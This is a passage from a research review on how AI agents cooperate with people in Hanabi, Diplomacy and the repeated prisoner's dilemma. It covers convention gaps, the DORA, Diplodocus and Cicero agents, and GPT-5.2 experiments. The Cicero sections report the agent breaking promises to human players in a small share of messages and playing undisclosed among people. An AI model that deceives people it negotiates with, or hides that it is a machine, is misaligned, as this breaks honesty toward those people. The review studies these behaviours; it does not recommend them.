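A larger experiment suggests that this depends on how the agent learned. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people each played four games with one AI partner and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. They answered eight questions about each partner's performance and teamwork. Agents trained with off-belief learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings, while the rule-based SmartBot and an Other-Play agent were rated about the same. The paper describes this near-tie as largely consistent with what Siu and colleagues found, but a near-tie is hard to reconcile with a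 clear preference for rule-based partners. The high ratings for off-belief agents are the more useful result because they show that people can prefer a learned partner.

### The convention gap

Scores and ratings reveal that two players fit together, but not whether they understand more than the hints literally say. Fukushima and colleagues measure this by comparing how often plays fail with how often they should fail if the hints had only their literal meaning:

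> convention gap = average predicted failure rate − observed failure rate

The prediction uses the hints and the cards the player can see, and a program can calculate it exactly because the deck's contents are known. Suppose hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue, with a rank from 2 to 5. If the red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, the card could be played only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4.

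The player now counts the copies she can't see. A red 2, a red 3, a red 4 and a blue 3 are visible in her partner's hand or the discard pile, and the blue stack contains a blue 2 and the other blue 3. That leaves one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. If the hints give no information about her other cards, the card is equally likely to be any of these eight. Three of them can be played, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. If players in this position failed one time in five, the gap on those plays would be 42.5 percentage points.

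Fukushima and colleagues prove that, over many games, the gap approaches zero if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown her, and her partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. In simulations of about two million plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

They then applied the measure to recorded and simulated two-player games:

| Who played the cards | Plays | Predicted failure rate | Observed failure rate | Gap in points |
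|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based AI pairs | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief agents, level 1 | 22,791 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief agents, level 5 | 24,871 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

If the human pairs had always played the card in their hand with the lowest literal risk, they would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time, about three times as often as they did, so caution alone does not explain their results. But these games come from hanab.live, a website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions. Fukushima and colleagues expect such players to rely on conventions more than most, so the gap between the two failure rates might be much smaller among friends playing casually.

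The figure for AI pairs is weak evidence about AI-only systems in general, because it comes from simulations of seven fixed-rule programs, most of which rarely or never take a risk. In 82 per cent of their plays, the card was certain to fit, so the gap on those plays is zero whatever the partner was trying to convey. The off-belief agents also play in AI-only pairs, and their gap rises at every level, from +1.6 to +21.7. Agents at higher levels play cards that look riskier on a literal reading, yet they fail less often than level 1 agents.

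### People with three kinds of AI partner

The games between people and AI systems come from a study published in 2017, so they include no learned agents. Two of the 228 participants made 53 per cent of the human plays, but this has little effect on the overall result. The gap is +14.6 if every participant counts equally and +16.8 without those two.

The study used three hand-written agents and picked one at random for each game. Outer gives hints that add information the person lacks. Intentional selects an action for the person to take, then chooses a hint to prompt it. Full does the same and also treats the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

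| AI partner | Predicted failure rate of people's plays | Observed failure rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |

People took similar literal risks with all three agents, but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. Differences between the participants don't explain this, because all 22 people who had played at least three games each with Outer and Full had a larger gap between literal risk and failure rate with Full.

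Outer's hints were, if anything, more literally informative than those of the other two. They ruled out 39 per cent of the possible identities across a person's hand, against about 36 per cent for the others. Yet when people played a card straight after a hint from Outer, the play failed 31 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent after a hint from the others. People seem to have treated Outer's hints as advice to play a card, when the hints often only described it.

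The pattern was similar when people played cards that no hint had pointed to. In human pairs, 22.3 per cent of these plays failed, compared with the 68.5 per cent expected if players had ignored what their partner's choices might mean. With AI partners, 84.3 per cent failed, compared with an expected 72.2 per cent. One possible reason for the higher rate is that a partner who mostly hints at playable cards leaves the unplayable ones unmentioned.

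A positive gap doesn't prove that two players share a convention. One player may prefer to point at playable cards while the other habitually plays whatever her partner points at. In a simulation of such a pair, Fukushima and colleagues found a gap of up to +15.5 points. Hesitations or chat that the game record doesn't capture could also produce a gap. A larger gap also doesn't mean better play. Full's own plays had a gap of +16.9 points and failed 15.4 per cent of the time, whereas Intentional and Outer almost never took risks or failed.

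### Which conventions people and agents use

To find the individual conventions behind these totals, Fukushima and Puphal sorted plays by what the partner had just done, what the hints had revealed about the card, how long ago the last hint was, and a few other features. They then calculated the gap in each situation.

Three quarters of the level-5 agents' gap comes from playing a card immediately after a colour hint. The player doesn't know the card's rank, so if the hint carried only its literal meaning, 41 per cent of these plays should fail, but only 0.8 per cent do. The agents have evidently learned that a colour hint marks a card as playable. People on hanab.live do the same, with almost the same gap (+40.9 points, against +40.3 for level 5).

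People and level-5 agents differ most clearly in their use of hints about one card that are meant to make the partner play another. In the two-player version of the finesse, for example, the players agree in advance which unmentioned card such a hint refers to. In 193 cases, a person played a card that no hint had touched, straight after a colour hint about a different card. The expected failure rate for these plays was 69.6 per cent, but the actual rate was 5.7 per cent. Level-5 agents rarely attempt such plays and gain little from them. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce this kind of hint, because agents trained with it interpret each hint as the move of a fixed lower-level policy that would not have used it this way.

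The pattern was nearly identical in a second collection of 1,858 games, but these came from the same website, so they confirm it only for this community. Even pairs who played together only once in the data, with each player appearing in at most two games, had a gap of +22.1 points. They may have met in games outside the data, but it seems more likely that they had learned the same system from the community. Unlike a level-1 agent, which can play with a stranger without a shared system, these players rely on a system they both already know.

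A large gap doesn't show how much a convention is worth to a team. To measure that, Fukushima and Puphal forbade the level-5 agents certain plays without retraining them. When the agents could no longer play a card immediately after a colour hint, they mostly waited a turn and then played it, and their average score fell from 24.1 to 22.1. When the researchers forbade them to play any card known only by its colour, the loss grew to 5.8 points.

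They also blocked eight narrower conventions. When each was blocked separately, the drops in score added up to 0.77 points, and most of that was no more than the drop from blocking random plays equally often. Blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, because the agents could no longer replace one convention with another. Agents allowed to retrain would probably lose fewer points.

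### What human models keep

Fukushima and Puphal also trained a human model on 1,700 games from the second collection, using the same kind of imitation as Carroll and colleagues in Overcooked. Copies of the model scored zero in every game they played together, so Fukushima and Puphal tested it with a level-5 agent as its partner.

The model had learned the common convention very well. When it played its newest card straight after a colour hint, its gap was +59.9 points, slightly above level 5's +56.8. It had not learned the rarer conventions. After a colour hint about a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with +61.3 for people. When it played a newest card that no hint had touched, it failed 95.5 per cent of the time. It had learned to make such plays, but not when people make them.

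The partner may explain part of this failure, but not all of it. Level-5 agents hardly ever give the hints that a finesse needs, so a real expert who expected those hints might also do badly. But a second model, which imitated level-5 agents and learned from the same amount of data, roughly matched the literal prediction on unhinted newest cards with the same partner. The human model's gap on those cards was −32.0 points.

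The conventions that disappeared were rare in the training games. Plays of unhinted newest cards, for instance, made up about 1 per cent of the total. More data might preserve them, since the models of level-5 agents became steadily more faithful as Fukushima and Puphal increased the training set to 20,000 games. This matters for the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, a Hanabi benchmark released in 2025 that tests agents with models of human players instead of people. Those models learned from 147,621 games and then trained further by self-play, but nobody has yet measured whether they can follow a finesse.

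## Self-trained agents among human players in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who each command the armies and fleets of a European power just before the First World War. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) describes it as a mix of teamwork and betrayal. Unlike Overcooked and Hanabi, where partners share a single score, Diplomacy can have only one outright winner. The players start out about equally strong, so nobody gets far without allies, but an alliance has to break up for one of its members to win.

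The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and wins by holding 18 centres. On each turn, all players write orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. The support counts only if it matches the other unit's order. If Italy supports an Austrian army into Bohemia but the army goes to Galicia, the support has no effect.

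In the full game, players talk privately in pairs before each turn, and their promises are not binding. The no-press version forbids talk, so players can signal their intentions only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit.

When a game ends in a draw, as many do, the main studies calculate each player's score by squaring their number of centres and dividing by the sum of all seven players' squares. A player with 10 centres, facing six rivals with 4 each, scores 100/196, or 51 per cent. The seven scores add up to 100 per cent, so equally good players average 14.3 per cent.

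### Why the self-play guarantee disappears

In two-player zero-sum games such as chess, the worst-case guarantee of self-play follows from the definition of equilibrium. Suppose the program plays m* and its opponent plays h* in equilibrium. The opponent can't gain by switching to some other policy h. Since it gains only what the program loses, the switch can't cost the program anything either:

> the program's payoff from (m*, h) ≥ its payoff from (m*, h*), for every h.

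In a balanced game, the program therefore at least breaks even on average.

With seven players, the payoffs still add up to a constant, but the payoffs of any two players do not. An Italian player who attacks Austria for no good reason may hurt both countries and help Russia. In equilibrium, Italy cannot gain by changing its policy, but Austria can still lose from the change. The definition of equilibrium also covers only one player changing policy at a time, whereas all six of the other policies change when a program trained against copies of itself plays six people.

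More computing power can't restore the guarantee. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a complex game may allow any number of conventions for cooperating, of which people use only a few. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, so the number of players isn't the whole problem. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that self-play succeeds in poker because the game offers few opportunities to cooperate.

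### An AI-only equilibrium in another population

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA without data from human games. On each turn of self-play, DORA lists candidate moves for every player, looks one turn ahead, and plays an approximate equilibrium among the candidates. The results train one neural network to judge positions and another to propose moves. A turn can allow more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders, so DORA also looks for new candidates by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time.

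DORA's first test was a popular two-player variant, France against Austria. Top players of the variant could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 per cent in 13 games as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, its overall average was 78 per cent. It had not reached an exact equilibrium, though. A program trained to beat it won about 86 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on DORA's settings.

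For the seven-player game, the researchers trained another DORA agent from scratch and tested it with programs based on human play. Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet on more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games. In every test, one agent played with six copies of another.

| Agent in six seats | Agent in the seventh seat | Score of the seventh |
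|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 11.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 1.1% |
| DipNet | DORA | 22.8% |
| DORA | DipNet | 0.0% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first run | 7.5% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second training run | 3.2% |

This directly tests what happens when an agent from an AI-only equilibrium joins another population, because only the other players change. DORA doesn't seem to be simply a weak player, since a lone SearchBot did not do well against six copies of it. Being alone isn't much of a handicap in itself either, since a lone SearchBot scored 49.4 per cent among six DipNets, more than twice as much as DORA did. DORA seems to play well mainly when the other players share its conventions. Even DORAs from different training runs don't share them, much like self-play agents in Hanabi.

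Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that started from human games and considered only moves that a model of human play proposed. One copy of this agent scored 36.3 per cent among six SearchBots, but only 3.2 per cent among six DORAs. Reinforcement learning therefore made it much stronger among human-like players without preparing it for DORA's equilibrium. These results did not show how DORA would do with people, because SearchBot and DipNet are programs.

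### Human-regularised search

An agent that imitates people fits in with them but copies their mistakes, and often plays worse than they do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) combined imitation with planning in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Their agent searches for good moves, with a penalty for departing from human play.

For one player on one turn, let Q(a) be the expected value of move a, let τ(a) be the probability that a human model gives it, and let π(a) be the probability with which the agent plays it. The agent chooses π to maximise

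> Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ. It is zero if the two are identical. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from τ.

To find the best π, take the derivative with respect to each π(a) and set it to zero, with a constant μ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1:

> Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ − μ = 0.

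Solving for π(a) gives

> π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose a move worth 0 with probability 0.9 and a move worth 1 with probability 0.1. At λ = 1, the popular move has weight 0.9 and the better move has weight 0.1 × e, or about 0.27. The agent plays the better move with probability 0.27/1.17, or about 0.23. At λ = 0.2, the better move has weight 0.1 × e⁵, or about 14.8, and its probability rises to 0.94. The two moves are equally likely at a λ of about 0.46. If a move had zero probability in the human model, the agent would never play it, however good it was.

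The agent compromises because the mixture above scores higher on its objective than either extreme. At λ = 1, the mixture is worth 0.16, copying people exactly is worth 0.10, and always playing the better move is worth 1 − 2.30 = −1.30 because of the penalty.

In Diplomacy, the value of a move also depends on what the other six players do. The search therefore applies the formula to every player repeatedly, each time using the average of its earlier predictions for the others. Jacob and colleagues prove that this process converges to an equilibrium of the game with the penalties included. The resulting predictions stay close to recorded human play but give less weight to clear mistakes.

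Adding search to a model of human play can make its predictions more accurate, presumably because people plan too. For chess players rated about 1900, a related form of search raised the accuracy of move prediction from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found that their search method predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and played much better.

### The no-press tournament

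Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used this kind of search throughout self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. It assumes that the players have different values of λ, between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the first turn it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001. If a move adds one percentage point to the expected score, its odds rise by only about 10 per cent at λ = 0.1, but by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ at λ = 0.0001, so Diplodocus will practically always take it. The human data therefore have little effect on its choice among candidate moves. They mainly affect what it expects other players to do and which positions it learns from.

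In 2022 the researchers ran a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that one player was an AI system but not which one, and they received an hourly wage so that they had no financial reason to collude. Four agents played 50 games each. Two were versions of Diplodocus, one was DORA, and the fourth, BRBot, had learned a best response to a human imitation model, much as Carroll and colleagues' agent had in Overcooked.

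| Agent | Average score with people | Rank among 43 regular participants | Average score in a mixed pool of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 | 13% |

The ranks use a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength and each player's assigned country. DORA did about as well with people as with SearchBots, so its results with these human-like programs were a fair guide to how it would do with people. The experts who later reviewed its games without knowing which agent had played them noticed bad tactics as well as bad cooperation. One observed that, as Turkey, it kept expecting Russia not to attack.

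Bakhtin and colleagues say that the margins of error are too wide to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The result against BRBot matters for the comparison with Overcooked because, among people, regularised self-play had only a small and uncertain lead over the simpler approach of training against a human model. Its lead was clear in the pool of programs.

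An agent that started self-play from a human model scored 15 per cent in the same pool, barely more than DORA, because its policy drifted away from human play during training. Restricting it to moves that the human model proposed raised the score to 20 per cent.

All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak. One complained that Diplodocus-High often repeated alliance proposals that the other player had turned down, so an agent can predict people well in general and still be slow to learn about the person it is playing with.

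People also learned from the agents. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes expert players on their experience of them. In one game, Diplodocus moved early into an Austrian home centre, which players of the no-press version would often take as an act of war. The human conventions that the agent trained on may therefore be changing, partly because of the agent.

### Cicero and the full game

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, plays the version of Diplomacy in which players can talk to each other. It combines human-regularised search with a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. The search plans moves for Cicero and the player it is addressing, and the language model writes a message that fits those moves. Other programs filter out messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

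Conversation also affects the search, because the human model takes into account what the players have told each other. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 per cent chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and it pulls back its own. If England refuses angrily, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its defences. If England agrees only on condition that Cicero's armies leave two important provinces, Cicero keeps them there, since leaving would make it too vulnerable. Cicero combines what people usually do after such a message with what the sender stands to gain, and has no separate lie detector.

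Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022, with 82 different opponents. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. The paper describes Cicero's score as more than double its opponents' average, which is correct but a little flattering. The scores in each game add up to 100 per cent, so a higher score for Cicero also lowers the average of the other six players. Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3 per cent.

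The website told users that some games might include AI agents, but participants didn't know Cicero was in their games. Bakhtin and colleagues found no in-game messages suggesting that anyone had noticed. The negotiation periods lasted only five minutes, which may have helped Cicero go undetected, since people also make odd mistakes when they're rushed.

### Cooperation or tactics

The league results show that Cicero could win against people who negotiate, but they don't show that its messages helped it win. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, using the published version of Cicero. They first had it play 180 games against itself. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and the other four were silent. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary messages, only information about moves, or random messages from old games.

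The content of the messages made almost no difference. The best condition added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, a difference within the margin of error, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Copies of Cicero already predict one another's moves with the same networks, so messages may give them little new information. People who receive random messages would probably stop cooperating with the sender, so this AI-only test can't show whether Cicero needs language when it plays with people.

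Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore also ran 24 games with two to four people each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them, compared with the 14 or so it would have won if all players had been equally good, since it held 99 of the 168 seats. For each of the seven countries, Cicero finished with more centres on average than people did. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9). Every game included at least three copies of Cicero, so part of its success may have come from how well the copies played with each other.

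To measure persuasion, the researchers asked human players for their planned orders before each round of talk and took Cicero's plans from its internal records. They counted a suggestion as successful if the receiver adopted a move that hadn't been in the original plan.

| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

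People were about twice as likely to follow another person's suggestion as Cicero's. They also thought 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from people. Yet a program that compared promises with orders flagged Cicero for breaking its word to people in 0.76 per cent of messages, and people for breaking theirs to each other in 1.5 per cent. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, so the exact rates are unreliable.

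The human players lied more often to Cicero than to each other. They marked about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 of roughly 5,150), compared with about 2 per cent of their messages to other people (45 of roughly 2,280). They knew from the start that some players were machines, and by the end they could tell which ones fairly reliably.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero relies on strategy and has not mastered communication. The persuasion results support this, but the finding that Cicero deceives people less does not show that it is worse at cooperating. Good allies are usually honest, even if the best Diplomacy players know when to deceive. Cicero's low persuasion rate might come from people's distrust of machines as well as from the quality of its messages. The same messages may have worked better in the 2022 league, where players assumed they were talking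 to other people. Nobody measured persuasion in that league, so we can't separate the two explanations.

Cicero's developers also acknowledge that it accounts for how a message affects the current turn, but not how it affects the relationship with the other player over the rest of the game.

### Language models since 2025

Newer agents need less special training, because general-purpose language models can play from a written description of the board. In 2025 the media company Every broadcast games of *AI Diplomacy*, in which a language model controlled each country. Eighteen models took part. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a standard test. The model being tested plays France in 20 games that include talk between players, while copies of a smaller model, Devstral-Small, control the other six countries.

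Duffy and colleagues also compared two models, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, with and without talk. Without talk, o3's game score was 3.1 points higher than Kimi-K2's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). With talk, the difference was 0.65 points and not significant. They suggest that o3 plays more strongly when it has no negotiated obligations. As with Cicero, the clear advantage is in moving units. However, 20 games are too few to show that talk narrowed the gap.

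Other tests leave out even more of the game's diplomacy. In its basic test, *SPIN-Bench* (2025) gives a model control of France, makes the other six countries passive and switches off negotiation. Its multi-agent games divide the seven countries among two to five agents. *DipLLM* (2025) trains a language model for the no-press game, in which players cannot negotiate, and tests it against six copies of another program, such as Cicero.

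In all four of these set-ups, every active player is a program. Games in the same one-against-six format showed how much DORA's score depended on the other players, so a high score against six copies of Devstral-Small may not carry over to games with people. Unlike DORA, language models have learned from human writing and can negotiate in ordinary English. This makes them less likely to develop completely private conventions, but it doesn't show whether people would trust them or keep promises to them.

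*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) comes closer to that question by comparing how people and language models negotiate. It uses a language model to label the tactics in their messages and relates these tactics to success in the game. But even if the tactics looked the same, people might respond to them differently once they knew a machine was using them, as they seem to have done with Cicero.

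*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses Welfare Diplomacy, a 2023 variant that changes the game's incentives. Players earn points each year for every supply centre they hold beyond their number of units, and the game ends after a fixed number of years with no single winner. Players can therefore do well by disarming together, but a player who disarms alone is easy to attack.

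## People and machines in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In Diplomacy, a player deciding whether to cooperate with a machine must also think about tactics and five other countries. The repeated prisoner's dilemma isolates that decision. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, see what the other did, and usually play again. In a common version, each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. After every round, the game continues with probability d, so it lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average.

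### How confident a player has to be

Defecting always pays more in a single round, but cooperation can pay in a repeated game because the other player can respond later. A conditional cooperator cooperates as long as its partner does. The strictest kind, known as grim trigger, defects for the rest of the game after a single defection. A player who adopts this strategy and one who always defects can expect these totals:

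| Player's strategy | Partner retaliates permanently | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | 3/(1 − d) | d/(1 − d) |
| Constant defection | 5 + d/(1 − d) | 1/(1 − d) |

If the partner is certainly a conditional cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ 0.5. Below that, the game is so likely to end early that a defector's expected losses from retaliation are smaller than the 2 extra points gained by defecting first.

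A real player is rarely certain. Suppose she thinks the partner is a conditional cooperator with probability p and a constant defector otherwise. Cooperating is at least as good when

> p × 3/(1 − d) + (1 − p) × d/(1 − d) ≥ p × (5 + d/(1 − d)) + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − d).

Multiplying by 1 − d and collecting the terms in p gives

> p ≥ (1 − d)/(3d − 1).

When the chance d of another round is 0.6, a game lasts 2.5 rounds on average. A conditional cooperator earns 7.5 points with another conditional cooperator, where a constant defector would earn 6.5. Against a constant defector, it earns 1.5 points instead of 2.5. The possible gain and loss are both 1 point, so the chance p that the partner is a conditional cooperator must be at least 0.5 for conditional cooperation to do at least as well as constant defection. At d = 0.75, the average game has four rounds. The gain rises to 4 points (12 instead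 of 8) and the loss is still 1, so a p of 0.2 is enough. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move, gives the same totals and thresholds.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however long the game lasts, so whether the players cooperate depends on their beliefs. A designer who controls both programs can make them both conditional cooperators, which sets p to 1. Programs that learn separately form their expectations through practice and may not end up cooperating. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes a comparison by Kasberger and colleagues between people and Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The same economic conditions favoured cooperation in both, but the algorithms cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky. The algorithms also sustained cooperation partly through a cycling strategy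 that people rarely use.

Nobody can set p for a person in this way. People already have an estimate from their dealings with others, and they may use a different one for machines.

### S#, an algorithm that talks

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked for an algorithm that could build cooperation with people as well as with other programs. They first compared 25 existing algorithms across a wide range of games with two players and two actions. S++ performed best overall and quickly learned to cooperate with copies of itself. But when it played people in four repeated games, the two sides cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

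S++ chooses among a set of strategies, called experts, which it computes from the payoffs before the game starts. It first identifies possible compromises, which in the dilemma above include earning 3 each, letting one side take 5 while the other gets 0, and alternating between such outcomes. For each of five compromises, one expert follows the compromise and another also punishes a partner who deviates from it. There are three other experts, including a cautious strategy that maximises the worst-case payoff and a simple learner.

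A punishing expert keeps punishing until the partner has earned less in total than it would have by keeping to the deal. A partner who defects once earns 5 points instead of 3, and then at most 1 in each round of punishment. After one round of punishment it has 6 points, the same as if it had cooperated throughout, so the expert needs a second round to leave it worse off. This is much milder than permanent retaliation but still makes defecting unprofitable if the game goes on long enough.

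To switch between experts, S++ keeps an aspiration level, which is the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It considers only the experts that could reach this level, picks one and follows it for m rounds. It then updates the level:

> new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff in those m rounds.

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the aspiration level changes. For example, if λᵐ is 0.9 and the program has an aspiration level of 3 but earns an average of 1, the level falls to 2.8. As the level falls further, the program again considers experts with lower potential payoffs.

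Crandall and colleagues' own algorithm, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), adds messages from a fixed list, which both players can send before each round. An expert may propose a plan, threaten to punish a deviation, praise the partner for cooperating, or announce that it forgives a past defection. Because the expert that writes the messages also chooses the moves, S# usually does what it has proposed. S# also uses its partner's proposals to narrow its choice of experts, as long as the proposed outcome meets S#'s aspiration. If the partner repeatedly fails to do what it proposed, S# uses the partner's proposals less often.

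In the final study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Without messages, neither human pairs nor mixed pairs cooperated often. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both kinds of pair. Two copies of S# cooperated about as often without messages as the other pairs did with messages. When the copies could exchange messages, they cooperated far more consistently than any pair that included a person.

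Crandall and colleagues attribute this gap to two human habits. Many people defected after both sides had settled into cooperation, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises. They estimate that human pairs would have cooperated nearly as much as pairs of S# if they had done neither. The estimate assumes that the players would otherwise have behaved the same way, which is unlikely if they had come to trust each other more. The results also combine three games, so they don't show how large the gap is in the prisoner's dilemma alone.

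Cooperation without messages remained difficult. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020) studies a sharing game in which players can settle on a fair arrangement that is safe but inefficient, or a riskier one that is more efficient. As with the belief threshold, two players may both prefer the efficient arrangement but fail to reach it because neither is confident enough in the other.

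### When people know that the partner is a machine

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation* (Bonnefon, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, 2019), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. The researchers told each participant which it was, but not always truthfully. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) explains that this separates the effect of how the machine plays from the effect of what participants are told about their partner.

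The bots drew more cooperation than human partners did, but *People don't learn to trust bots* in Scientific American reported that they drew less when participants knew they were bots. Each version of the bot played 50 rounds with at least 150 people, and participants' bias against the bot did not fade as they saw it cooperate. In a further experiment, the researchers told players that people seem to do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this had no effect.

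The bot may have contributed to the result by adapting. Speech Technology's *The Dilemma of AI Transparency* reports that it initially aimed for mutual cooperation but changed its strategy after repeated defections. If so, people who began by defecting against a partner they knew was a bot would have made it less cooperative, which could have confirmed their suspicion.

People may defect against a machine even when they expect it to cooperate. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, also asked participants what they expected their partner to do. A summary by the NOMIS Foundation, which supports research, describes nine experiments using four classic social dilemmas and a new game called Reciprocity. Participants expected AI partners to be as cooperative as people, but were less willing to return that cooperation. They cooperated less only when doing so served their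 own interests, and they reported guilt about exploiting people but not machines.

In Baumann's terms, this is greed, not fear. Anwar and Georgalos note that the pattern is clearest in single-round games, where no value of p makes cooperation profitable. People who cooperate in such games must have some other reason, such as a sense of fairness, which seems to matter less when the partner is a machine. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, senior author Ophelia Deroy gives the example of drivers who never let self-driving cars join the traffic. Each driver gains a little, but the waiting cars then form their own traffic jams.

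*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) concludes that people exploit cooperative machines in some cultures but not in others.

### A language model as the partner

Anwar and Georgalos tested 234 people in Lancaster and Birmingham between March and June 2026. In three of the four treatments, participants knew they were playing GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model. Depending on the treatment, they could chat with it before every round, once before each match, or not at all. In the fourth, they played another person and could chat before every round. Everyone played seven matches, each with an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round, and the AI kept no memory from one match to the next.

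Each player earned 30 points for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player nothing. Compared with always defecting, trying to cooperate over an average match of five rounds gains 45 points with a conditional cooperator and loses 17 with a constant defector. Trying to cooperate therefore has the higher expected score if a player believes the probability of facing a conditional cooperator is above 17/62, or about 0.27. This probability is the belief threshold.

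| Partner and chat | Participants | Participant cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 48.9% | 45.3% |
| AI, chat before each match | 72 | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Person, chat before every round | 54 | 76.3% | 69.0% |

One conversation before the match produced almost all of the increase in cooperation, and further conversations added less than a percentage point. In an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler with the same payoffs but only human players, talking before every round raised cooperation by about 11 points compared with talking once. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use the extra conversations to repair cooperation after a defection. Cooperation with GPT-5.2 needed little repair because the model cooperated in the first round of at least about 90% of matches in every treatment.

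The last column exaggerates the difference between AI and human partners. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so cooperation in its matches depended mostly on the participant, while in a human pair either player could end cooperation. Participants' own behaviour is a better measure of how they treat machines. Their cooperation rate was 8.4 percentage points higher with the AI than with a person, a difference just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.051). In the last three matches, the difference was 3 points (p = 0.56).

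### Strategies on each side

To infer strategies from moves, Anwar and Georgalos estimated which mixture of six simple rules best explained the choices, allowing for occasional mistakes. These are the estimated shares for people:

| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, chat before each match | AI, chat before every round | Person, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
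| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
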